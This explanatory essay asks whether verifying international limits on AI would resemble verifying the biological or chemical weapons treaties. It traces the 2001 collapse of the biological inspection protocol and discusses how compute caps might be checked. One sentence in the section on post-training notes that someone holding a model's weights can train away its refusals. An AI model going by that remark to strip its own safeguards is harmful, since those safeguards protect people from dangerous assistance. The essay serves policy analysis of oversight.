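# Does verifying limits on AI resemble verifying the ban on biological weapons or the ban on chemical weapons?

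## What does verifying a ban involve, and what would be verified in AI?

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) is an international treaty that bans weapons made from living organisms or from toxins, the poisons that organisms produce. The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) bans weapons that work by chemical poisoning. Most of the equipment and knowledge needed to make either kind of weapon is dual-use, meaning it also has permitted uses. A fermenter can grow bacteria for a vaccine or for an attack, and some ingredients of nerve agents are also used to make pesticides and flame retardants.

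Almost every state has joined both the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Biological Weapons Convention, but only the chemical treaty has inspectors. Its standing inspectorate has made thousands of visits to chemical plants. An attempt to create inspectors for the biological treaty collapsed in 2001. Like chemistry and biology, AI is dual-use, and people who want international limits on it often look to these two treaties for a precedent. Which one fits depends on what inspectors would have to find out, and on how AI developers make and run their systems.

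### Two tasks for an inspector

Verification means collecting and judging evidence on whether parties are keeping an agreement. It usually starts with a declaration, a party's own report of its relevant facilities and activities. Inspectors then check whether the declaration is true and whether the party left anything out.

Being able to inspect declared factories does not mean being able to find undeclared ones. Inspectors at a declared factory know where it is, can compare its records with its equipment, and can return the next year. Anyone looking for an undeclared factory has to start from satellite pictures, trade data or informers, and the factory may not exist. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, learned this in Iraq. A timeline from the U.S. Department of Energy shows that the agency uncovered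 a covert weapons program there in 1991. Iraq had long been open to IAEA inspectors by then. The IAEA spent the next several years reworking its system so that inspections could check whether a state's declaration was complete as well as correct.

Researchers divide the problem in AI the same way. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) says a verifier must confirm that declared uses of large-scale AI computing follow the rules and that there are no undeclared uses. An undeclared use could take place in a secret building or in a known data center.

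A party that wants to cheat will pick the route least likely to be detected, so a verification system is about as strong as its weakest part. Suppose inspectors would catch nine in ten false declarations but only one in five hidden sites. A cheat who knows these odds will build a hidden site, so the chance of detection is one in five. Baker and colleagues add that this rule of thumb doesn't cover a party that commits small violations in several places at once.

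Treaties provide for two main kinds of inspection. A routine inspection is a scheduled or randomly selected visit to a declared site. It implies no accusation and mostly serves to check declarations. A challenge inspection is a short-notice visit to any site, requested by a party that suspects a violation. It can cover undeclared sites, but only those that a party already suspects.

### How much do inspectors have to catch?

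*Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (Woolf 2011), a study for the US Congress, says that no treaty is "100% verifiable". During the nuclear arms talks of the 1970s, American officials called a treaty adequately verifiable if they had high confidence of detecting militarily significant violations in time to respond and offset the advantage. The IAEA's safeguards rules similarly aim at "timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material" (quoted in the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*).

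Both standards set a minimum size for the violations that must be detected and a time limit for detecting them. Between countries with thousands of warheads, one hidden missile would change little, but several hundred might change a great deal. Discovering the violation after the missiles are deployed is much less useful than discovering it while the factory is still being built. The Reagan administration wanted a stricter test that also covered minor violations, because ignoring them was politically damaging. Woolf found little difference between the two tests as they were presented in testimony to the Senate.

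Inspections can also deter violations they might not catch. A government tempted to cheat weighs the expected gain against the burden of concealment plus the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty. Inspections make detection more likely and concealment harder, since the violator must build new facilities or alter old ones, and may end up less sure that its hidden weapons would work. A one-in-three chance of exposure could deter a state that expects a modest gain and fears sanctions, but might not deter one that expects a decisive advantage.

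Any penalty for a violation depends on other governments. Woolf describes the last steps of verification as political judgments about whether the evidence amounts to a violation and what to do about it. Many American critics of the Cold War treaties argued that monitoring did not matter, because the United States would not respond to Soviet cheating even if it had proof.

Governments have not yet agreed on what would count as a significant violation in AI. A training run slightly over an agreed limit would probably matter little, but a secret model far ahead of all rival models could matter very much and might take only months to produce.

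### The two treaties

The BWC, the first treaty to outlaw an entire category of weapons, opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. It has 189 member states, according to the BWC Implementation Support Unit's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling* (2025). Members promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire biological weapons, and to destroy any they have or turn them to peaceful purposes. A member that suspects another of breaking the treaty can consult it or ask the UN Security Council to investigate. Under a 1986 agreement, members are also supposed to exchange information every year on subjects such as laboratories, disease outbreaks and vaccine plants. As of September 2025, the most reports submitted in any year was 113, so more than a third of members sent nothing even in that year. No inspectorate checks the reports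 that do arrive. The support unit has four posts and mostly organizes meetings and handles paperwork.

The BWC has no inspectors, so the world learned from defectors that the Soviet Union had secretly developed biological weapons while a member (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024, *Governing dual-use technologies*). The draft that failed in 2001 would have added mandatory declarations, randomly selected visits and challenge investigations, according to Tucker, in *The Fifth Review Conference of the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention (BWC)*. Members are still discussing compliance and verification in a working group, which has its tenth session in Geneva on December 7–11, 2026, according to *Biological Weapons Convention Working Group on the Strengthening of the Convention*, a notice from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA).

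The CWC took effect on April 29, 1997. Its members may not develop, produce, acquire, stockpile, transfer or use chemical weapons, and they must destroy their stocks and destroy or convert the factories that made them. The treaty created the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), based in The Hague, which now has 193 member states. Members declare their weapons and their civilian facilities that handle certain listed chemicals, and OPCW inspectors check both. The OPCW's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (2025) reports that by the end of August 2025 inspectors had carried out 3,518 inspections related to weapons and 4,891 in the chemical industry, across more than 80 countries. It also reports that members have destroyed all 72,304 tons of chemical weapons they declared.

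The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) also provides for challenge inspections, though no state has ever requested one. Under *Article IX*, any member can request an inspection of "any facility or location" in another member's territory. The inspected state may get as little as 12 hours' notice before the team reaches its border. It cannot refuse the inspection, but it may shield sensitive equipment and information unrelated to chemical weapons. Only the OPCW's Executive Council can stop the inspection, by a three-quarters vote of all its members (31 of 41).

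In Syria, inspectors completed only one of the two tasks of verification. The country joined the CWC in 2013 and declared a stockpile of more than 1,300 tons, and in January 2016 the OPCW confirmed that all of it had been destroyed. But the OPCW was never able to confirm that the declaration was complete. Its staff documented numerous chemical attacks in Syria after the country joined, and in some cases identified the Syrian armed forces as responsible.

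### How developers make and run a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Developers train each one on specialized chips, usually many thousands of them, in data centers that supply electricity, cooling and very fast connections between the chips.

The model begins as a large set of numbers with more or less random values. During training, software feeds it a passage of text, has it predict the next fragment, measures the error, and adjusts all the numbers slightly to reduce the error. The software repeats this across trillions of fragments, over weeks or months. The finished numbers, called the model weights, are stored in a file, which is enough to run the model with suitable software and hardware. Copying the file is easy compared with producing it. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte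 and fits on a portable drive.

The next stage is post-training, the further training of an already trained model. In fine-tuning, developers train the model on a smaller set of chosen examples. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and the training software strengthens behavior that scores well. Post-training turns a predictor of text into an assistant that follows instructions, writes software or declines dangerous requests. Someone who has the model's weights can also use post-training to remove those refusals.

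Running a finished model, called inference, takes far less computation per answer than training took in total. But serving millions of users still occupies a great many chips, often of the same types that developers use for training. This makes it hard to tell from outside a data center what workload, or computation, its chips are running. Baker and colleagues call it a large leap from locating a data center to determining how its owner uses it.

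Proposals for limits on AI often use two units. A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one arithmetic operation, such as an addition or multiplication, and training compute is the total number of FLOPs used to train a model. An H100-equivalent is an amount of hardware that can do as much arithmetic per second as one H100, a chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022. A chip that is three times as fast counts as three H100-equivalents. The conversion is rough because chips also differ in memory and in how quickly they exchange data.

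A worked example connects the two. An H100 can perform at most about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second in a number format common in training, and a real training run might achieve 40 percent of that. Ten thousand of them running for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, would perform

10,000 × (4 × 10<sup>14</sup>) × (8.64 × 10<sup>6</sup>) ≈ 3.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP.

In principle, 1,000 chips could reach the same total in a little under three years. A patient violator could therefore break a limit on training compute while respecting a limit on the number of chips. Baker and colleagues count AI development as large-scale if it uses thousands of high-end chips over multiple months, and they largely exclude smaller activities from their analysis.

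### What an AI agreement might limit

One possible rule is a cap on training compute, which would forbid training a model with more than an agreed number of FLOP. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) examines how to verify such a cap. Inspectors would locate the world's AI chips, rule out the facilities too weak for a large training run, and then establish that the rest had not carried one out. A data center's owner would have to account for enough of its chips' working hours to show that the remaining hours were too few for a violation.

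Another is a required test before release. In an example from Baker and colleagues, the test measures how much a model would help someone obtain weapons of mass destruction, and the developer could not release the model at large scale until it had dealt with any risk judged unmanageable. The inspector needs to know that the developer tested the same model it later released and that the results are genuine, while the number of chips matters less.

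An agreement could also ban a class of research, such as work on methods that let developers reach a given level of ability with much less computation. Evidence of a violation would then be in what researchers write, discuss and try out, and some of their experiments might need few chips.

No AI agreement comparable to the bans on biological and chemical weapons exists. On November 23, 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). He suggested that countries could start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight (The Express Tribune, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, 2026). In the United States, the White House and some leading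 AI companies have issued a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, but *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) describes it as a voluntary step toward self-regulation.

Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, argue that the political feasibility of an AI agreement can depend on verification. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, are confident that constraints on developing and releasing frontier models can be verified and independently audited. Scher and Thiergart are also hopeful, but they judge that the vast majority of the methods they survey still need years of research. Until those methods are ready, they expect that physical access to data centers would often have to take their place.

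For now, the BWC and the CWC can only be compared with proposed limits on AI, and the answer may differ from rule to rule. Inspectors would look for large numbers of chips under a compute cap, a particular file of weights under a required test, and the work of what may be a handful of people under a research ban.

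## Why did the talks on biological weapons inspections collapse in 2001?

The talks collapsed because the negotiators could adopt the draft agreement only by consensus, and the United States rejected it in July 2001. The US government argued that inspections modeled on the chemical treaty could not work for biology because the two industries differ too much. Other governments also had serious objections to the draft, and doubts about verifying a ban on biological weapons predated the ban. The differences between the two industries can be used to test which of them AI resembles more.

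### Why the 1972 treaty had no inspectors

Britain wrote the first drafts of the BWC but did not believe that inspectors could verify compliance with it. In 1968 Frederick Mulley, a Foreign Office minister, told an international disarmament committee that verification in the usual sense was impossible. Britain reasoned that a fully effective system was "beyond the wit of man to devise", but that weaker arrangements could still make joining the treaty an acceptable risk, according to *Compliance & Enforcement in the Biological Weapons Regime* (2019), a study from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute.

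Under the British draft of 1969, the UN Secretary-General would have investigated complaints that a state had used biological weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union, which did most of the negotiating, removed this provision. In the final treaty, a complaint goes straight to the Security Council, where each of the five permanent members can veto an investigation of itself or an ally. Countries that join the treaty also promise to pass national laws against biological weapons and to help the victim of an attack if the Council finds that a violation has endangered it.

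In 1980 the members agreed that any of them could call a meeting of experts to discuss a suspected violation. They first held such a meeting in 1997, after insects ravaged potato crops in a Cuban province and Cuba accused the United States of biological aggression. Both governments were satisfied with how the meeting was handled, but it reached no verdict on the accusation.

### The expert study of 1992–93

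The Gulf War of 1991 drew attention to Iraq's biological weapons program, and negotiators were making quick progress on the CWC and its inspection system. At the BWC's review conference that September, some members proposed negotiating inspections for biological weapons too. The United States blocked the proposals, according to *The BWC Protocol* (Ward 2004). Kenneth Ward, who was deputy head of the American delegation to the later talks, writes that Washington considered verification extraordinarily difficult and beyond the reach of any international system. The United States accepted a technical study as a compromise.

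VEREX, the expert group that carried out the study, met four times in Geneva between March 1992 and September 1993. It was asked to look for measures that could determine whether a state was making or keeping biological agents "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for peaceful purposes. This standard is hard to apply to dual-use work because it depends on the work's purpose.

VEREX examined 21 measures. Off-site measures included reading scientific publications, collecting trade data, exchanging declarations and taking satellite pictures. On-site measures included interviews, visual inspection, audits of records, sampling, medical examinations and permanent monitoring by instruments or staff. For each measure, the experts asked what information it would and would not provide, whether it could distinguish permitted from prohibited activity, what it would cost, and how it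 would affect research and commercial secrets.

The Ad Hoc Group of Governmental Experts' *Report* (1993), known as the VEREX report, concludes that no single measure could reliably show whether a state was violating the treaty. Combining measures could help, for instance by checking declarations against satellite pictures and visits, but some weaknesses would remain and in some cases grow. Overall, the experts judged that some of the measures would strengthen the treaty from a purely scientific and technical standpoint.

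The negotiators also heard about two trial inspections, one held by the Netherlands and Canada at a large vaccine facility and the other by Britain at a pharmaceutical pilot plant. All three governments reported that the access they gave had not compromised commercial secrets. Two trials among friendly governments are weak evidence of how a suspicious rival would behave as an inspector. The negotiators agreed that protecting secrets needed more work.

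Governments that wanted inspections could cite the favorable overall judgment in these findings, while skeptics could point out that the experts had tested only a few example combinations and had not proposed a working system. Ward calls the results "vague and inconclusive", but says that the study kept the idea under consideration until American policy changed.

### Six years of negotiation

American policy changed after President Clinton took office in 1993. His administration shared the earlier doubts about verification but thought that a weaker agreement could still deter violations by making biological activities more open. In September 1994, a special conference of BWC members set up the Ad Hoc Group to draft a legally binding addition to the treaty, known as the protocol. The group's mandate, reprinted in Dando and Whitby (2025), called for measures that would apply to all relevant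 facilities and be reliable, cost-effective and as non-intrusive as possible.

The mandate also covered other subjects, because the conference worked by consensus and could not have adopted it otherwise. Western governments mainly wanted measures to check compliance and to improve the members' existing information exchanges. Russia wanted definitions of the treaty's key terms. The Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, wanted more trade and scientific cooperation in biology. In Ward's view, this bargain doomed the talks from the start.

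Russia proposed definitions that could have weakened the ban. When it asked to define more than a dozen terms, including "biological weapon", a Canadian delegate asked whether the Soviet Union had violated the treaty because it did not know what the words meant. Russia also wanted the protocol to set quantities of dangerous organisms below which a facility would count as compliant. Since the BWC prohibits agents according to their purpose, such thresholds would have protected small offensive programs from any challenge. Ward suspected that this was the aim, given that Russia had inherited the huge Soviet program.

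Negotiators also had a long dispute over export controls. Iran, China, India and Pakistan led an effort to restrict national controls on exports of biological equipment and to abolish the Australia Group, in which mostly Western countries coordinate such controls. They considered the controls discriminatory and harmful to development. Western governments replied that the BWC forbids them to help anyone make biological weapons.

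Western governments also disagreed about what the system should look like. The European Union wanted one much like the system for chemical weapons, with broad declarations, random inspections and a large organization. One faction in the US government agreed, but another thought the comparison with chemical weapons was false and wanted limited declarations, strong challenge inspections and a small organization. According to Ward, US policy started near the second faction's position and slowly moved toward a mix of the two, and the split left the country unable to lead.

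From 1997 the group worked on a "rolling text", a draft in which square brackets marked disputed wording. Revill, Borrie and Lennane (2022), two of whom had taken part in the negotiations, counted 1,222 opening brackets and 1,221 closing ones in the last version. In *Back to the Future for Verification in the Biological Disarmament Regime*, they write that by 2001 most Western governments had stopped using the word "verification" and spoke instead of enhancing confidence in compliance.

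### What the composite text would have required

Tibor Tóth, the Hungarian ambassador who chaired the group and had also chaired VEREX, tried to break the deadlock on March 30, 2001, with a compromise of about 210 pages known as the composite text. He kept most of the agreed wording and replaced the disputed passages with his own solutions, which he said should make all delegations unhappy.

The text would have created an international organization with a technical staff and a 51-member Executive Council. Pearson, Dando and Sims (2001), in *The Composite Protocol Text*, go through its provisions article by article. They were strong supporters of the protocol, but their account of the rules is detailed. Each state would first have declared any offensive biological program it had run since 1946, up to the date it joined the BWC, and its defensive programs of the previous ten years. After that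 it would have declared the following every year:

- programs and larger facilities for defense against biological weapons (biodefense);
- laboratories with the maximum level of biological containment;
- high-containment laboratories of more than 100 square meters, if they had made vaccines or certain other products or had genetically modified an organism or toxin on an agreed list;
- containment facilities for plant diseases, above the same size;
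- certain kinds of work with listed organisms and toxins, such as turning them into aerosols;
- certain plants producing vaccines, microorganisms or biological pest controls.

By design, these rules left out most of the biological industry. Several European governments expected to declare only tens of facilities each. By comparison, Britain had declared more than 550 plants at over 150 sites under the chemical weapons treaty.

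The organization could have made at most 120 visits a year worldwide. Between 60 and 90 would have been randomly selected "transparency visits" to declared sites, a form of routine inspection. Between 6 and 30 would have been visits that states requested for technical help. No state would have received more than seven random visits in a year, and no facility more than three in five years. Within these limits, a state's chance of a visit would have risen with the number of facilities it declared.

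Host states would have kept a great deal of control over visits. *Hurdles Cleared, Obstacles Remaining* (Rissanen, 2001) reports that the host would have decided the nature and extent of all access inside a facility. The visitors' final report could not have mentioned that the host had refused a request. Some governments wanted visitors to check whether declarations were accurate, but the draft text referred only to "increasing confidence" that they were consistent with a facility's activities.

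If one state doubted another's declaration, or thought the other had left out a facility, it could have asked for clarification. The other state would have had 30 days to answer in writing. If necessary, a meeting would have followed, and then a suggestion that the questioned state offer a visit. If that state offered none within 21 days, the Executive Council could have ordered one, by a two-thirds vote if it could not reach consensus.

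The text provided for investigations of more serious suspicions. A field investigation would have examined an alleged attack or a suspicious outbreak of disease, and a facility investigation would have been a challenge inspection of a suspected site. The rules for starting an investigation varied with the circumstances.

| What the request concerns | When the investigation would go ahead |
|---|---|
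| Alleged attack on the requesting state's territory | Unless three-quarters of the council voted against it |
| Alleged attack on another state's territory | Unless a simple majority voted against it |
| Suspicious outbreak on the requesting state's territory | Unless two-thirds voted against it |
| Suspicious outbreak on another state's territory | Only if a simple majority voted for it |
| Suspected facility | Only if a simple majority voted for it |

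The last rule was much weaker than its equivalent in the CWC, under which any 11 of the 41 council members can keep a challenge inspection going. Under the composite text, an accuser would have needed 26 votes to start one if all 51 members voted. The inspected state would again have had the final say on access.

Even so, some governments found the investigations too strong. Russia and China wanted to remove investigations of suspicious outbreaks, which could have covered a case like the 1979 anthrax outbreak near an illicit Soviet facility in Sverdlovsk. Pakistan wanted a right to refuse investigations on national security grounds. The European Union, however, found the investigations too weak and wanted every one to go ahead unless the council voted to stop it.

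By the end of the spring session in May 2001, about forty countries had accepted Tóth's text as a basis for finishing the talks. China, Cuba, Indonesia, Iran, Libya, Pakistan and Sri Lanka had called for a return to the rolling text. The Americans said almost nothing while the new Bush administration reviewed its policy, and Rissanen warned that their silence was spreading distrust. Ward argues that the talks would have failed even without the American rejection, because Russia and several non-aligned states would have held out for terms the West could not accept. Revill and his co-authors agree at least that the group was still some way from a robust agreement.

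### The American argument

On July 25, 2001, Donald Mahley, the head of the US delegation, told the group that the United States could not support the text, even with changes. Whitehair and Brugger report in *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection* that the policy review had found 37 problems with the text. The full speech is in USINFO's *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001), which the State Department distributed.

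Mahley began with the number of sites. The usual inspection system needs a reasonably complete list of the places where a violation could occur. The American government estimated that the relevant facilities in the United States alone numbered "in the thousands, if not the tens of thousands", though Mahley gave no breakdown of the figure. Facilities also opened, closed and moved often, so he concluded that no list could stay accurate and complete for long.

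In Mahley's view, almost any facility that does biological work on a significant scale could be diverted to weapons work. If negotiators had listed only the most dangerous sites, they would therefore have left out many with the same potential, and the choice of which to list would have been close to arbitrary. A violator could have read the rules and used a site that did not have to be declared.

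Inspectors would then visit only a random sample of this arbitrary list. If a country had 5,000 relevant sites and had to declare 50 of them, seven random visits a year, the most that the composite text allowed in any one country, would reach 14 percent of the declared sites but only 0.14 percent of the relevant ones. A violator at one of the other 4,950 sites would face no random visits. Most visits would also go to countries with large, open biological industries, because those countries would declare the most facilities. Mahley considered them the least likely to be building weapons, and he did not think the visits would deter a violator.

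Mahley argued that more thorough visits would not have solved the problem. The American government had considered the most intrusive inspections physically possible, which it thought most other countries would reject anyway. It concluded that even these would not provide "useful, accurate, or complete information". If this is true, even a perfect list of sites would not be enough, but Mahley did not describe the analysis behind the claim. Ward later offered one reason: nearly all the equipment is dual-use, and a legitimate plant can grow a large quantity of a weapons agent from a starter culture within days. A clean inspection therefore reveals little about what the plant might do the following month.

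Mahley weighed these small benefits against the harm to honest parties. In biotechnology, a plant's capacity can reveal the size of a company's market, and an ordinary-looking arrangement of equipment can give the company its advantage over competitors. Companies would have to hide so much that they could never be sure what a visitor had inferred from the rest. Hiding things would also look suspicious, and a rival company or hostile government could exploit this by making false accusations. The accused company could then clear itself only by revealing secrets, perhaps after its business had already been damaged.

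Biodefense posed a similar problem. The United States had the largest program that any participant had described, and knowledge of its weak points could help an attacker. Rules that covered all biodefense work would expose those weak points, while narrower rules would let a violator hide an offensive program in facilities it did not have to declare. Mahley thought that the composite text had both problems to some degree, and that no redrafting could avoid the choice between them.

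He also objected to the attacks on export controls and to the Russian attempts to define the treaty's terms, and he doubted that the US Senate would approve the text. These complaints were specific to the text negotiated in Geneva, but his main argument was about biology and would apply to any protocol built on declarations and routine inspections.

At a press conference the same day (USINFO, *Mahley News Conference on Biological Weapons Protocol*, 2001), Mahley said that challenge inspections, which investigate suspected sites, including undeclared ones, had not been among the main American objections. He thought they could have some value if aimed at particular suspicions, though not in the form the protocol gave them. He also said that the United States had held since 1991 that the BWC could not be verified, that he had made the same points under Clinton, and that lobbying by drug companies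 had not decided the matter.

### Three criteria for an inspectable industry

Many negotiators had taken the chemical treaty as their model, and Mahley called the comparison "seriously flawed". The precursors of chemical weapons (the ingredients consumed in making them) are dual-use too, yet he believed that chemical inspections could work. His explanation amounts to three criteria:

1. There are few relevant sites. The economics of making precursors limits production to a small number of plants, so an inspectorate of realistic size can visit all of them regularly.
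2. The sites are recognizable. Precursors are toxic and corrosive, so the plants that make them need distinctive infrastructure.
3. An undeclared site is suspicious in itself. The rules require every such plant to be declared, so the discovery of one that is missing from the list immediately raises questions about its purpose.

By Mahley's account, biology fails all three. There are too many relevant facilities to catalog, and visiting even the declared ones as often as chemical plants would take a larger and more specialized staff than any government in the group was willing to consider. Their equipment does not distinguish them from other laboratories and factories. Most of them would legally stay off the list, so a facility's absence from it would not be evidence of a violation.

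The third criterion depends on the other two. A missing declaration is suspicious only if observers can recognize a relevant site and the rules cover every such site, which is practical only when there are few. When all three criteria hold, searching for hidden sites is much easier. Someone who finds an undeclared precursor plant can demand an explanation without first proving that anyone made weapons there, but would learn almost nothing from finding an undeclared room with a fermenter.

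The number of sites a treaty lists is also a poor guide to the first criterion. Pearson and his co-authors expected the biological protocol to cover about a tenth as many facilities as the chemical treaty, but only because its drafters had chosen narrow rules. Mahley was instead counting the places where a violation could occur.

His criteria cover only finding and listing sites. He dealt separately with what inspectors can learn inside and how a visit burdens the host. An industry could have a few unmistakable plants and still be hard to inspect if inspectors learned little from a visit or the host had to reveal too much.

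### The end of the talks

An official in Geneva told Whitehair and Brugger that the United States was the only country at the July session that did not support the protocol. Most of the others saw no point in negotiating without the United States. The group spent the remaining weeks on a report about its work, but could not agree on one because members disputed whether it should blame the United States for the collapse.

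The BWC's members next met at their Fifth Review Conference, which opened in Geneva on November 19, 2001. John Bolton, the US under secretary of state for arms control, began by naming countries that Washington believed were violating the treaty. The delegates later agreed on much of a final declaration, including support for disease surveillance and national laws against biological weapons. On December 7, the last day, the United States proposed ending the Ad Hoc Group's mandate and holding annual meetings instead.

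Brugger writes in *BWC Conference Suspended After Controversial End* that no other country wanted to end the mandate. European officials said the proposal had come without warning, and one called it sabotage. Bolton replied that the last day is "when you negotiate" and that his delegation had hinted at its position for weeks. A State Department official said the real obstacle had been a dispute over whether the declaration should mention treaty violations, which Iran and others opposed. With no agreement likely, the delegates suspended the conference for eleven months.

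When the treaty's member states returned in November 2002, they finished in only four days. Meier's *Bare-Bones Multilateralism at the BWC* reports that they agreed to meet once a year until 2006 on subjects such as national laws and codes of conduct for scientists, but not on verification. They left the Ad Hoc Group's mandate in place. Ward noted in 2004 that the group still existed legally, although it had been inactive since August 2001.

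## Was biology unverifiable, or was the 2001 decision political?

Donald Mahley's reason for rejecting the protocol was mainly technical. He said inspectors could not learn enough at biological sites to justify the risks. Many critics thought the real reasons were political. The dispute matters for AI because if inspections would have failed due to the nature of biology, they would probably also fail for a technology with similar features. The protocol's collapse is a much weaker guide to what is possible elsewhere if governments just did not want inspectors.

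### What both sides accepted

The two sides disagreed less about biology than their language suggested. Shortly before Mahley's speech, Barbara Hatch Rosenberg's *Allergic Reaction* (2001) answered the objections that American officials were already raising. She supported the protocol but accepted that nobody could verify the BWC by the American standard of reliably detecting militarily significant violations in time, and said the protocol had never been meant to do that. In September 2000, Mahley had similarly told Congress that the United States had never expected an "effectively verifiable" treaty and wanted more openness about dual-use facilities, which could make cheating harder.

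Supporters expected the protocol to work by making violations riskier and more expensive. Rosenberg borrowed an argument from Douglas MacEachin, a former CIA deputy director for intelligence, that a government seeking biological weapons would ideally hide the work in a commercial plant, where purchases of dual-use equipment look normal. If it had to declare the plant and might receive visitors, it would probably move the work to a secret site. A secret site is harder to run, and any sign of it could lead to close surveillance or a challenge inspection.

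*Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention*, a September 2001 editorial from the Harvard Sussex Program, a research group on chemical and biological weapons, described the aim similarly, saying that declarations, visits and investigations would together make a government less certain that it could hide a weapons program.

This reasoning depends on how much a violator loses by moving to a secret site. A violator that needs a large plant with specialized staff loses a lot. Mahley's doubts about deterrence look sound if the violator needs only a few ordinary rooms, because it then loses little by moving.

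### Replies to the American objections

American officials complained that the composite text covered too few of the relevant sites. Rosenberg replied that the United States had caused much of this weakness. By her account, American negotiators insisted on loopholes for biodefense facilities, and in 2001 they opposed declaring any production plants except those making vaccines. They were also responsible for the ban on taking samples during visits and the rule that gave the host control over access. Almost all other Western governments had wanted a stronger text.

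Her account makes the complaint look insincere, but it does not rebut Mahley's broader claim that even the most intrusive inspections would produce little useful information. Outsiders had little evidence to check that claim against because, according to Rosenberg, the United States had given the negotiators no official report of any trial visit of its own.

The argument about business secrets was weaker. Mahley testified in September 2000 that chemical inspections had shown that confidential information could be adequately protected, and that he was confident of achieving equal protection in biology. Ten months later he told the Ad Hoc Group that companies could never be sure what a visitor had inferred. Rosenberg added that the CWC was more intrusive than the protocol and already covered many of the same sites, including most drug factories, since companies make most drugs chemically. Drug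 companies also admit inspectors from the US Food and Drug Administration and from countries that import their products. A company may have more to fear from visitors from rival countries than from a drug regulator, but it clearly can show outsiders around a plant without ruining its business.

On export controls, Rosenberg pointed out that the composite text contained only guidelines. Each state could decide for itself how to apply them.

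At the review conference in November 2001, John Bolton added the objection that violators could have joined the protocol, declared nothing incriminating and enjoyed a "safe harbor". Pearson, Dando and Sims (2002) answered him almost line by line in *The US Statement at the Fifth Review Conference*. In August 2001 they had already published an evaluation of Mahley's speech, in which they called the rejection a huge mistake based on illogical assessments. Against Bolton, they argued that violators would probably have stayed out of the protocol, because joining would have raised their chance of exposure. States that joined would have had to make work on biological weapons a crime, which they said would also have hampered terrorists. They also noted that Bolton had accused several countries of violations without saying whether the United States would use the BWC's existing complaint procedures.

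By predicting that violators would stay out, they concede part of the argument. Inspectors cannot visit a country that has not joined, so the protocol would mainly have drawn attention to such a country's absence. The Soviet Union is also a counterexample to the prediction, since it joined the BWC and ran a huge weapons program anyway. A government may prefer to join and lie if it expects staying out to raise suspicion.

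### Trial visits

Trial visits provided some evidence of what visitors could learn. Rosenberg counted 12 that other countries, mostly American allies, had reported during the negotiations. Half of them involved more than one country or included foreign observers. In every case, the countries concluded that visits not prompted by an accusation would increase confidence in compliance, and that hosts could protect their secrets.

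Rosenberg explained that such a visit is meant to show what a facility can do and doesn't have to show exactly what its staff are working on. Experienced inspectors can judge whether the equipment makes sense for the stated purpose and fits what is publicly known about the site's products. They might notice, for instance, that a plant has far more fermenters than its vaccine sales could explain. But if the capacity fits the product, they cannot tell from looking at the equipment whether the plant has also made something else.

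Like the two trials that the negotiators had heard about in 1992–93, these had cooperative hosts who presumably had nothing to hide. Such trials can show that an honest host is able to explain what its plant does, but not how often visitors would catch a dishonest one. The Harvard Sussex editorial proposed more demanding trials, in which countries from different regional groups would practice on each other's biodefense and industrial sites.

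### Visits to the Soviet program

A harder test of verification took place outside the negotiations. The Soviet Union had hidden much of its weapons program inside Biopreparat, an organization that officially made medicines and vaccines. In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, defected to Britain and described the program. After Britain and the United States protested privately, the Soviet Union let an American and British team visit four Biopreparat sites in January 1991.

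The team learned a good deal from these visits, even though its hosts denied any weapons work and limited what it could see. At Obolensk, south of Moscow, the team found a steel chamber that looked suited to testing how explosions spread germs through the air. The visitors did not believe the hosts' innocent explanations.

In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the program. That September, Russia, the United States and Britain agreed to exchange visits, starting with nonmilitary sites. American and British teams visited four places in Russia in 1993 and 1994. Russian teams visited three in the United States, two of them owned by the drug company Pfizer, and one in Britain.

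Military sites were supposed to come next, but the three governments never agreed on the terms, and the exchange lapsed. In September 2001 the Harvard Sussex editorial listed three Russian military facilities that the United States still had unanswered questions about: Ekaterinburg, Kirov and Sergiyev Posad. All three had done offensive work in Soviet times. Ekaterinburg, then called Sverdlovsk, was the site of the 1979 anthrax outbreak.

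These visits count against the claim that inspectors can learn nothing useful at a biological site. Specialists who walked through the buildings and questioned the staff found good reasons for suspicion. However, a defector had told them where to go and what to look for, which was help a routine inspector would lack. A team choosing sites at random from a long list would have been much less likely to reach Obolensk or know which rooms to ask about.

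The visits also showed how a host can stop an investigation. The American and British teams could enter only the sites that Moscow agreed to open, and had no right to inspect others they suspected. A challenge inspection would at least have been harder to refuse. Rosenberg argued that if the protocol had existed in 1979, a challenge over Sverdlovsk would have forced the Soviet Union to bar the inspectors in open defiance of the treaty, and that the attention might have slowed the later growth of its program.

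### American biodefense secrets

On September 4, 2001, six weeks after Mahley's speech, *The New York Times* revealed three secret US biodefense projects. The CIA had built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomb, a Pentagon agency had assembled a small production plant from commercial equipment, and the Defense Intelligence Agency was planning to make a genetically modified strain of anthrax like one Russian scientists had described. Officials said all three were defensive and legal. Some arms control experts disagreed, especially about the bomb, because the BWC bans weapons as well as the germs inside them.

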